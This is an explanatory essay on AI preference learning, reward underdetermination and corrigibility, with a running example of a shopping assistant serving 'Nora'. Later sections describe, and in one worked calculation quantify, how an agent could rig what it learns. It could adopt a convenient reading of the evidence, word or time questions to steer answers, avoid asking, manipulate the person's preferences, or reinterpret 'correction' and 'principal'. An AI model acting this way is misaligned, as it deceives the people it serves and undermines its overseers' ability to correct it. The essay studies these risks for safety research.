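# Incentives to Reinterpret or Rig Preference Learning When Human Values Are Underdetermined

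## How a machine learns what people want, and where it has a choice

In preference learning, an AI system infers its goal from what people do, which of two options they pick, and how they correct it. Engineers turned to this approach because goals are hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. A programmer could patch the rule each time a loophole appeared, but much of this patching might be unnecessary if the machine could learn the rule from the people it serves.

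People make mistakes, so the same act can be explained by what someone values or by an error in how they pursue it, and their behaviour often doesn't show which explanation is right. A system that learns its goal from behaviour has to choose one explanation and act on it, and some may suit it better than others. It might adopt a convenient one, arrange to see evidence that favours it, or influence people until it becomes true.

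### Reward functions, policies and planners

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes to represent what a person or agent values. For example, Nora, an office worker, eats lunch in a restaurant most days and says she would like to save for a holiday. Her reward function, which nobody can observe directly, assigns points to a good lunch and to money in the bank, and so determines how many lunches a holiday is worth to her.

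Her colleagues can observe part of her policy, which is what she does in each situation. She goes to the restaurant on an ordinary day, eats a sandwich at her desk when it rains, and goes to the restaurant again if a friend invites her. The policy also covers situations that have never come up, such as the restaurant doubling its prices.

The planner is the process, including its errors and biases, that turns Nora's reward function into this behaviour. She might add up a year of lunches before she decides, or look only at today's bill, which always seems small. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as p(R) = π, where the planner p takes the reward function R and returns the policy π.

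A value attribution is a planner and a reward function that together explain a person's behaviour. At least two attributions predict the same restaurant bills for Nora. She may plan carefully and care more about lunch than about the holiday, or she may care more about the holiday and plan badly. A budgeting app should leave her alone under the first attribution and remind her about sandwiches under the second.

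The two reward functions can even be exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens in his hand would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign of a strong hand. The call fits both explanations, even though they imply opposite preferences about who wins.

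### Uncertainty and underdetermination

Some of the doubt about Alice is uncertainty, which more evidence would reduce. If she played a hand knowing Bob's cards, an ordinary observer would learn a good deal from her choice about whether she wanted him to win. A person's values are underdetermined when all the evidence leaves them open, so that further observation of the same kind cannot settle them.

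Behaviour alone does not show whether an action reflects a person's values or a mistake. Suppose Alice sees that Bob's hand is weaker than hers and folds anyway. Most people would conclude that she wanted him to win, but only by assuming that she had not blundered. This is a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a value or as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that in practice we could tell whether she had blundered or wanted Bob to win, but add that we already make a huge number of such assumptions when we judge one another. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, they suppose an observer who knows the human's policy completely and can predict every action. This observer would learn nothing more by watching, yet would still have to choose between value attributions. They go on to prove that preferring the simplest attribution does not help.

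Underdetermination is sometimes harmless. If every outcome scored ten points more, Nora would make the same choices, so watching her would never reveal the extra points, and nobody serving her would need to know about them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a way to tell when ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, given unlimited observation, and let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. If the true reward function is R\*, a learner may end up with any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). The ambiguity is harmless if every such R′ also gives g(R′) = g(R\*).

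Nora's case fails this test because her two value attributions predict the same data but imply different things about what to do for her. Her case is also harder than the one the formula describes, because writing the data as f(R) assumes we know how a reward function turns into behaviour. With Nora, we are trying to find that out as well as the reward function itself.

### Three settings in which machines learn goals from people

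Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of behaviour and searches for the reward function that the behaviour maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse learner only observes the person, and in the standard version it assumes that the person acts optimally, or optimally with some random noise. This amounts to choosing the planner before looking at any data.

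In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the outset what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They point out that a robot that notices its owner wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. It should always aim to maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to depend on. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions, and the person a reason to explain where the spare coffee is instead of silently making a cup as efficiently as possible. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind for the block-building game Minecraft. When it has made a wall too tall and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks.

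Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three processes. People evaluate the system's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their evaluations, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is no longer the only method developers use to train a language model after its initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside training on example answers and training on tasks with checkable results.

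RLHF has a planner in it too, though practitioners rarely use the word. Typically an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one, and the usual statistical model of that choice, named after Bradley and Terry, puts the probability of picking the first at

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores that the two answers deserve by the annotator's own values. This describes a person who usually picks what she values more and slips more often when the scores are close. It has no place for an annotator who reliably prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Fed her choices, the model records confidence as something she values.

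The settings also differ in how they encourage a system to handle uncertainty about what people want. An assistance game gives the system a reason to learn more before acting. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages a model from asking what the user meant, because it rewards single responses that people rate highly.

### Reinterpreting, steering and changing the person

All three settings contain a learning process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a rule that uses a history of actions and observations to assign probabilities to reward functions. Designers often keep only the best-fitting reward function, which is the special case where one candidate gets all the probability.

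Suppose an assistant orders Nora's lunch and is scored on how well it satisfies the goal it has attributed to her. Restaurant meals are easy to arrange, while helping her save for a holiday is slow and prone to setbacks, so the assistant scores better if her goal turns out to be restaurant meals. It could respond to this incentive in three ways.

The assistant might reinterpret the evidence it has, which means adopting a convenient conclusion about what a person values without changing the evidence. For example, it could infer from Nora's record of lunches that she is a careful planner who loves restaurants. Someone who audited the data would find nothing wrong with them, because reinterpretation changes only the inference.

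The assistant might instead influence which evidence it receives. It asks Nora what she would like at noon, when she is hungry, and never on the day her bank statement comes. She answers honestly every time. The problem is that the learning process lets the result depend on when the assistant chooses to ask. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who cannot decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and who will treat either parent's answer as final. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

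The assistant might also change Nora herself, by sending her photographs of food and discount vouchers until she does care more about restaurants than about travel. Its reading of her would then be correct, and an accurate learning process would confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a milder, related case, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy, and naively concludes that they like the product. The sales figures can't settle whether the advertisements gave the buyers a new preference or pushed them to act against the one they had, which is again a question about value attribution.

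These can overlap, since an agent that manipulates Nora also changes the evidence it learns from her. The distinction still matters because a measure that stops one of the three may do nothing about the others. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which works from a fixed set of comparisons gathered beforehand, from online RLHF, which gathers more during training. With a fixed set, for example, the system has no new evidence to steer during that round of training, but it can still settle on a convenient reading of the comparisons it has. The next set may also come from people who have spent a year using the system, which may have changed what they want.

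Formal models can leave out one of the three. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the quantity that encodes the human's values is fixed by definition. The robot can learn it well or badly but cannot alter it, so the model cannot represent an assistant that changes Nora's tastes. That simplification was reasonable for their purposes, but it means we can learn little about this risk from good behaviour in the model.

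### Corrigibility and reflection

If a system does settle on the wrong goal, people will want to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist being shut down or having their preferences modified. They set out at least four requirements:

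- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes making sure that any new agent it builds is corrigible too.

An agent that maximises some goal U has a default incentive to resist being given a different goal, because it will usually expect less of U after the change. This is true even when it knows that the different goal is the one its programmers had intended. Nayebi (2026) notes that part of the appeal of corrigibility is that it requires much less than a specification of everything people value.

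Having an agent learn its goal from people looked like a natural way to make it accept correction. If an agent is sure of its goal, replacing that goal means the agent will achieve less of it. But if the agent's lasting aim is to serve a goal that only the human knows, then a correction, or a person reaching for the off switch, is evidence about that goal, and the agent should do better by accepting it than by resisting. Soares and colleagues already doubted that this would work when the mistake was in how the agent learns.

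A later paper, *Human Control* (2023), describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Somebody has to decide what counts as inappropriate influence and who the overseer is, or more generally who the principal is (the person or body whose instructions and corrections an AI ought to accept). A capable agent may form its own views on both questions.

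Reflection is an agent's re-examination of its own goals and concepts, especially when its picture of the world changes. People do it too. Suppose a woman promises to respect her father's wishes, and years later he develops dementia and asks for things he would once have refused. She still intends to keep the promise, but she now has to work out what "his wishes" refers to, which the wording of the promise doesn't settle. An AI that had learnt to accept correction from its principal could similarly have to work out what "correction" or "principal" refers to, and one of the available readings might be much more convenient for it than the others.

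Someone designing or assessing such a system can save work by taking the questions in order. The first is which value attributions fit the evidence, and whether they imply different actions. If they do, the next is whether the system does better under one than under another, since without some gain it has no incentive to prefer the convenient reading. The third is whether the system's own actions can affect what it learns. If they can, the designer may be able to rebuild the learning process so that steering brings no advantage, but will still have to choose the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour. Whether the system has changed the people themselves needs a separate check, because even a sound learning process will accurately capture the changed values. These questions must be answered before it is clear what self-serving interpretation would look like in a trained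 language model, and what to look for. Whether trained corrigibility would survive reflection comes last, because it depends on the answers to all the others.

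## Working out which values fit the same behaviour

Nora has another habit. She snacks every evening, and every morning she says she wishes she hadn't. Suppose an assistant does her grocery shopping and must decide whether to put crisps in the basket. It can read her in at least two ways:

- Attribution A: she values snacking, and her morning remarks are a habit of speech, like grumbling about the weather.
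- Attribution B: she values her health, and the evenings are lapses.

Both predict a snack every evening and a regretful remark every morning. By Bayes' rule, new data change the odds between two hypotheses like this:

odds of A to B afterwards = odds of A to B beforehand × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A and B give the data the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If an assistant starts with odds of three to one for A over B, it will still have those odds after observing a thousand evenings.

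The assistant might try to leave the planner out and ask only how well the data fit each reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this likelihood has no value until someone assigns a probability to each planner:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

Suppose a designer believes that 20% of people lapse in the evening as B describes, that 10% make habitual remarks as A describes, and that no other planner would produce this behaviour. The behaviour is then twice as probable if Nora values health as it is if she values snacking, so the assistant favours B. If the designer swaps the two guesses, the assistant favours A. Its conclusion therefore reflects which planner the designer thought more common.

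### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with Nora's complete policy π when p(R) = π. Their Theorem 1 is that any reward function can be made compatible with any policy by pairing it with some planner. The proof defines a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Nora's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

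Three of the compatible pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, matter for the rest of the argument. Each puts all the information about Nora into either the planner or the reward function and leaves the other almost empty.

- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner returns π for every reward function, so R can be zero everywhere. Nora wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
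- The greedy planner with a reward for doing what she does. The greedy planner picks whichever action scores highest right now. Let R_π give 1 point to the action that π takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner then reproduces π exactly.
- The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. This planner picks the lowest-scoring action. Under −R_π, Nora's actual action scores −1 and everything else scores 0, so the planner reproduces π again.

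The step from the greedy pair to the anti-greedy one works for any attribution. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) fits Nora's behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it equally well while attributing the opposite values to her.

The shopping assistant would act on these attributions quite differently.

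| Attribution | What Nora values | How she pursues it | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Snacking | Competently, with habitual remarks | Buy crisps |
| B | Health | With lapses in the evening | Leave the crisps out |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She does the same whatever she values | Anything, since no outcome scores better than another |
| Greedy | Doing exactly what she does | By taking the best-scoring action | Keep her routine as it is, regret included |
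| Anti-greedy | Avoiding everything she does | By taking the worst-scoring action | Prevent her routine |
| B with both signs flipped | Damage to her health | By planning as if she wanted the opposite | Harm her health |

### What a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show that an agent that doesn't know the reward function can miss out on a lot of reward. That paper studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the true reward function from the start. The theorem is that if the signal could be wrong in any way, every policy has some possible true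 reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose the robot has ten hours, and R gives one point for each hour in the shower. The reverse gives one point for each hour anywhere else. A robot that spends k hours in the shower misses 10 − k points under R and k points under the reverse. These always add up to ten, so at least one of them must be five or more, which is half the most it could miss.

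The general case has the same form. If a policy earns a total of G over t steps under a reward function R with values between 0 and 1, it earns t − G under the reversed reward function, 1 − R. Let M and m be the best and worst totals that any policy could earn under R. The policy's regrets under the two reward functions are M − G and G − m, which add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. To apply this to people, Armstrong and Mindermann treat the human policy as a corrupted copy of the policy that would best serve the human's values.

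This is a worst-case bound. If the assistant has good reason to think that Nora cares about her health, it will probably serve her well by leaving out the crisps. The bound also holds only if the reverse reward function remains possible. A similar theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies when the set of possible reward functions is large enough. Its simplest illustration has two states and one candidate reward function for each. No policy can do better than alternate between the states, which loses half the attainable value under both candidates. A designer who can justify removing candidates from the set can escape the bound, but by Theorem 1 the justification can't come from behaviour.

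### What stays open even when the planner is known

Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward function. One is rescaling, such as doubling every score, which is harmless. The other is that the observer has seen the person in too few environments. Someone who walks to work through the park may like the park or just the shortest route, and an observer could find out which by watching what she does when the park closes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments removes this second ambiguity. It need not remove the ambiguity about Nora's snacks, because the observer doesn't know how far her behaviour is from optimal in any of those environments.

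Skalse and colleagues worked out in detail what remains open when the planner is known. Even a perfectly rational person's choices leave more than scale undetermined. One can add a term to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action, γ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and Φ assigns any number to each state. Roughly, this pays a bonus on arriving somewhere and takes it back on leaving. The bonuses cancel along any path except for a term that depends on where the person started, so the best course of action stays the same.

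Their results on comparisons show that an annotator who makes mistakes can reveal more about her values than one who never does. Suppose she always prefers answer X to Y and Y to Z. Her choices give the order, but they don't show whether a coin flip between X and Z would be better for her than a certain Y. Now suppose she picks X over Y 99% of the time and Y over Z only 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in value is about 4.6 between X and Y and about 0.2 between Y and Z, so the coin flip is clearly better. These gaps are reliable only if her errors follow the model's formula. They are unreliable if, for example, she slips because she is tired or favours whichever answer comes first.

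Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone when each settles something the other leaves open. They add that, within a single environment, most sources seem to leave similar things open. For most sources, this ambiguity causes no trouble for computing the best policy in that same environment, but it can if the environment changes.

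Suppose Nora orders the dish of the day, which is fish half the time and stew half the time. An observer who can infer that the order is worth 1 point to her on average still can't tell whether each dish is worth 1, or fish is worth 102 and stew −100. The difference doesn't affect her ordering until the restaurant serves stew every day. Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards depend on how an action turns out, and the probabilities of its outcomes change in a new environment, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount.

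All of these results assume the right planner, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit the standard models perfectly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises exactly how far a person's policy can depart from each standard model before the learner draws faulty conclusions. A designer can use this to work out how much error a given planner can tolerate, but still has to decide which planner is right. For Nora, that includes deciding how she weighs the future. If she discounts it at a constant rate, her evening and morning preferences should agree, but if she gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, she may sincerely prefer health in the morning and crisps at night. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024)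 extends the analysis to people who discount in the second way.

Economists face the same choice when they infer preferences from behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare economists' methods with those of machine learning and find that both fields arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities, in which better options are exponentially more likely. In the economic models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the researcher can't see all their reasons. But in reward learning from comparisons, the formula usually represents mistakes. If Nora occasionally takes a slower route home, she had a reason under the first interpretation and made a mistake under the second. A navigation app might therefore leave her alone in the first case and correct her in the second, even though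 each route's probability is the same in both.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this would work for value attributions. They measure complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

The length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible attribution is the single character "0". They therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, which can carry out six basic operations with short programs:

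- attach the zero reward function to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function
- run a planner on a reward function to get a policy
- reverse the signs of a planner and its reward function
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it
- turn a policy into the reward function R_π.

Each of these operations takes a line or two of code in an ordinary programming language. Chaining them together turns any compatible attribution into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own reverse. A language counts as reasonable if chaining the operations adds at most c bits to the program, for some c that seems intuitively small.

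All three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest attribution that fits the behaviour (Proposition 7). Running that attribution's planner on its reward function gives π. Wrapping π in an indifferent planner and attaching zero reward then gives the first degenerate pair, adding at most c bits. The other two come from turning π into R_π instead.

Proposition 8 applies the same reasoning to reversed signs. If (p, R) fits, then (−p, −R) also fits, and its length differs by at most c. A preference for simplicity therefore does little to show whether Nora wants to be healthy or ill.

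However, a few bits can matter, because a common form of simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. A ten-bit advantage would favour one attribution by about a thousand to one. But the argument gives no reason to expect the sensible attribution to be reliably shorter, so the prior can't be relied on to favour it. A planner that minimises a score takes no more code than one that maximises it, and which is shorter may depend on small details of the language.

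Penalising running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as π. The greedy planner is slower because it has to check π once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid this slowdown if planners can read the reward function's source code. Others had suggested to them that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

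### The part that remains a conjecture

These propositions show that the degenerate pairs are simple, but not whether the sensible attribution, the one that people would endorse, is any more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they offer arguments but no proof. A proof would be hard to give because it would need a formal definition of "sensible", and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

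They argue partly from the detail of human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full attribution would have to say how strong this effect is for each person and each purchase, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So any particular attribution contains information about whoever made it, in addition to what is in π. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for separating values from errors, without success.

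The weak point is that a complex attribution need not be more complex than the behaviour it explains. Nora's behaviour comes from a brain, so the shortest program that reproduces it will be long too. That program may work by running a sensible planner on a sensible reward function. If so, the sensible attribution would be about as short as any attribution could be, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they have to be built from π. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with this possibility.

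The best reply is that a sensible attribution also determines how far Nora falls short of her own values in each situation. In the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere, so it takes almost no code to describe. A program that gives both her behaviour and her errors in detail should be longer than one that gives the behaviour alone, unless there is a short way to calculate the errors from the behaviour. No one has found such a calculation, though one may exist. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but much less certain than the propositions. If it were false, the degenerate pairs and the reversed attribution would still be within a few bits of the sensible one.

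This argument doesn't undermine physics, even though one could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists every event. Physicists mostly need a theory to make correct predictions, including predictions about experiments that nobody runs, and two theories that agree on all of these are interchangeable for that purpose. Nora's policy π already contains the equivalent predictions about her. The assistant needs her reward function to choose actions on her behalf that she might not have chosen, and attributions that agree completely about her behaviour can disagree about those actions.

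### Whether richer evidence would settle it

Talking to Nora would not settle whether A or B is right, because her answers are behaviour too, and the policy π already includes everything she would say in reply to any question. If she insists that she means her morning remarks, her insistence is sincere under B and more of the same habit under A.

Suppose Nora buys a cupboard with a time lock and puts the crisps in it. Most people would now reasonably favour B, because A as originally stated gave no reason to expect the purchase. A defender of A could reply that Nora enjoys making resolutions as well as breaking them. We find that far-fetched because we have a view of what people are usually like. Watching other people buy time locks wouldn't establish that view by itself, since each of them might also enjoy making and breaking resolutions. People often agree about one another's motives, and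 Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

Learning from better-designed questions still requires such assumptions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks its teacher for extra demonstrations that focus on particular features of a task. The method then treats the teacher as highly rational about those features and much less so about the rest. The designers supplied this assumption, which is a plausible model of someone following a request to pay attention and probably improves on treating all demonstrations alike.

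Examining how a person reasons is more promising, because the theorems concern only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, who called Bob's bet, and write two short programs that might describe her thinking. In the first, she wants to win money, so she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she wants Bob to win, so she estimates her chance from his manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who could read the code could tell which outcome Alice wanted.

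This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Brains have no variable names, so even with a perfect scan, a researcher would have to decide which patterns of activity count as desires and which as beliefs or impulses. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a function that maps the model to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

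Still, brain data could make some attributions much less plausible. If Nora's morning remarks engaged the same brain processes as her other serious plans, they would be harder to dismiss as a verbal habit. We would need a premise linking those processes to what she values, but people might agree on that more easily than on a premise about snacking.

### How much the degenerate pairs matter in practice

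No competent designer would build an assistant that believes Nora values nothing, or that she is trying to ruin her health. Standard methods rule out such conclusions by fixing a planner before they use the data, and this can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The assumption that drivers choose their routes fairly sensibly seems close enough to the truth.

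The greedy pair is an exception, because a system can come close to it by accident. A video site that treats every click as a sign of what the viewer wants is using something very like a reward for doing what people already do, so it cannot account for a viewer who keeps clicking but wishes she would stop.

The other degenerate pairs matter mainly because they prove that fit and simplicity aren't enough. For a system in use, the danger comes from pairs like A and B, where both attributions are ordinary and people who know Nora well could disagree about which is right. Excluding the absurd attributions doesn't help decide between A and B.

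### The same problem in philosophy

Quine had earlier described a similar problem in interpreting language. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that one?" doesn't settle the question, because the linguist must also translate "same", and can adjust that translation so that the speaker's reply fits either meaning. An observer can likewise always adjust their assumptions about Nora's planner to protect a reading of her values.

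Davidson, in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), explained why the two unknowns can't be worked out separately. People accept a sentence as true because of what it means to them and what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither must assume something about one to work out the other. Davidson proposed assuming that speakers are mostly right, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Charity rules out the anti-greedy Nora, who gets everything wrong. It has more trouble choosing between A and B, because she gets her evenings right under A and her mornings right under B.

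Lewis, in a 1974 paper also called "Radical Interpretation", gave the interpreter much more information. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including those about his brain, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He argued that an interpretation must satisfy certain constraints. For example, it must represent Karl as broadly rational and as having the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with his history. Lewis expected the right constraints to leave no serious ambiguity. He said that if someone showed him two interpretations that fit the constraints perfectly but really differed, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

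That is an optimistic view of the same situation. Lewis's constraints play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and neither come from behaviour. Quine was more pessimistic and held that there may be no fact about which translation is correct. Perhaps there is also no fact about whether Nora "really" values snacking, but the assistant would still have to decide whether to buy the crisps.

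### Listing the attributions that matter

A designer can't list every attribution of values that fits the behaviour, because every reward function fits. It is more useful to look for the attributions that would change what the system does.

1. Write down the decisions the system will make, and the conditions in which it will make them. For the shopping assistant, the decision is what goes in the basket.
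2. Find the behaviour that bears on those decisions and could be either a value or an error. Write an attribution for each reading, with a planner as well as a reward function, and check that it accounts for everything the person does and says.
3. Look for an observation that would separate the attributions without stretching either of them. If one is available at reasonable cost, collect it. The problem may have been ordinary uncertainty.
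4. Work out the best action under each remaining attribution, in the conditions where the system will operate. Merge those that lead to the same action.
5. Test the method on the greedy pair and on an attribution with its signs reversed. If it rejects them, find the premise that made it do so and write it down.

A designer might also consider that Nora values snacks and enjoys complaining about them afterwards. This fits her behaviour, but the assistant would buy crisps just as it would under A, so the two can be merged. Asking her to choose next week's shopping in advance might be informative if she had never done it before. But suppose she already does this, and always leaves crisps off the list and then buys them herself on the way home. Under A, the list is another good intention that she doesn't hold, while under B, buying the crisps is another lapse. The designer still has to consider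 both A and B, because they fit what she does but disagree about whether the assistant should add crisps to her shopping.

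## Finding out whether the agent gains from a convenient reading

Nora's shopping assistant could adopt either reading A, under which she values snacking, or reading B, under which she values her health and lapses in the evening. Being able to adopt either doesn't by itself give the assistant a reason to prefer one.

Suppose the designers give the assistant a fixed prior, meaning probabilities for the candidate reward functions that they set before it sees any data, and the assistant updates these by Bayes' rule. It then can't choose what it believes. A convenient but false belief also won't help it if it earns points only for giving Nora what she in fact values. If she values her health, giving her crisps earns it nothing, however confident it was in A.

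Assistance games have this structure, because the shared reward depends on the person's actual preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the assistant sees how much reward its action and the person's earned together, but not what a different action would have earned. The assistant's conclusions about the person affect its reward only through the actions the two then take, so a convenient mistake tends to lower its reward.

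### When a convenient reading pays

A convenient reading can pay under any of three conditions:

- The agent's score depends on the reward function it ends up learning. If the assistant concludes that Nora values snacking, it earns points for snacks from then on, whatever she values.
- Training has rewarded some readings more than others. Suppose a developer trains the assistant on how often customers accept a basket unchanged, and baskets with crisps do well. Training will then strengthen whatever habits of interpretation put crisps in baskets.
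- The agent has to complete a definition that its designers left open. Suppose the assistant must place as many orders as it can, but only orders that Nora approves, and nobody has said whether silence counts as approval. Watching Nora won't settle how to use the word, and the assistant can place more orders if silence counts. "Correction" and "principal" could be open in the same way for a corrigible AI.

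A designer can read the code that computes the score to see whether the learned reward function feeds into it. The effects of training are harder to see, because a system can acquire a habit without calculating how much reward it brings. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. By this definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward internally. So finding no reward calculation in the assistant wouldn't rule out a habit of choosing convenient readings, and the designer would also have to examine which readings training rewarded. Where definitions are left open, the designer can list the terms the agent will have to interpret and check whether any interpretation makes its goal easier to reach.

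The incentive is easiest to calculate when the score depends on what the agent learns.

### What a policy is worth while the goal is still open

Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy under a learning process as

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

Here π is the agent's policy, no longer Nora's. A complete history of the agent's actions and observations is written h, ξ is the agent's prior over environments, and ρ is the learning process. For each history, the formula averages the scores that the candidate reward functions would give it, weighted by the probabilities that ρ assigns to those functions at the end of that history. It then averages the results over all the histories that π might produce.

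In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is fixed, so one policy can beat another only by producing histories that score higher on it. Under this formula, a policy can also win by producing histories that lead the learning process to favour a reward function that gives higher scores.

Designers have a good reason to use the probabilities at the end of the history. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is evenly split on whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It can make one cake or three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it judges its later actions by its present beliefs, each cake or death is worth half a point. Asking leads to one cake or three deaths with equal probability, which is worth 1 point on average. Without asking, the agent will cause three deaths, worth 1.5 points, so it avoids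 asking. If it instead judges its actions by what it will have learned by the end, asking is worth 1 point half the time and 3 points the other half, an average of 2, so it asks.

The correction doesn't always help. Suppose the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1 point and staying undecided is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question again. Its prediction doesn't change its goal, because the learning process uses only answers the agent has received.

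### What the wording of a question is worth

Suppose the shopping assistant works by this formula and treats Nora's answer to one question as final. It scores 10 if it adopts A and plans for it, because crisps are easy to supply, but only 1 if it adopts B and plans for that, because health improves slowly. A plan made for the wrong attribution scores 0.

If the assistant doesn't ask, it stays at 50:50. Planning for A is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and planning for B is worth 0.5, so it buys crisps.

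It could also ask in one of two ways. An evening wording, such as "Would you like something nice for tonight?", leads Nora to endorse A with probability 0.9. A morning wording, such as "Shall I help you stop snacking?", leads her to endorse A with probability 0.3. The two questions are worth

- evening: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1
- morning: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7.

The assistant would therefore give up to 5.4 points to use the evening wording instead of the morning one. If only the morning wording were available, it would rather not ask, since silence is worth more, at 5 points.

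A capable agent could choose its answers like this in many ways. Armstrong suggests that it could ask people when they are tired, use ambiguous language, or pick its hypothetical cases carefully. Many people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple examples could present whichever case leads to the conclusion it prefers.

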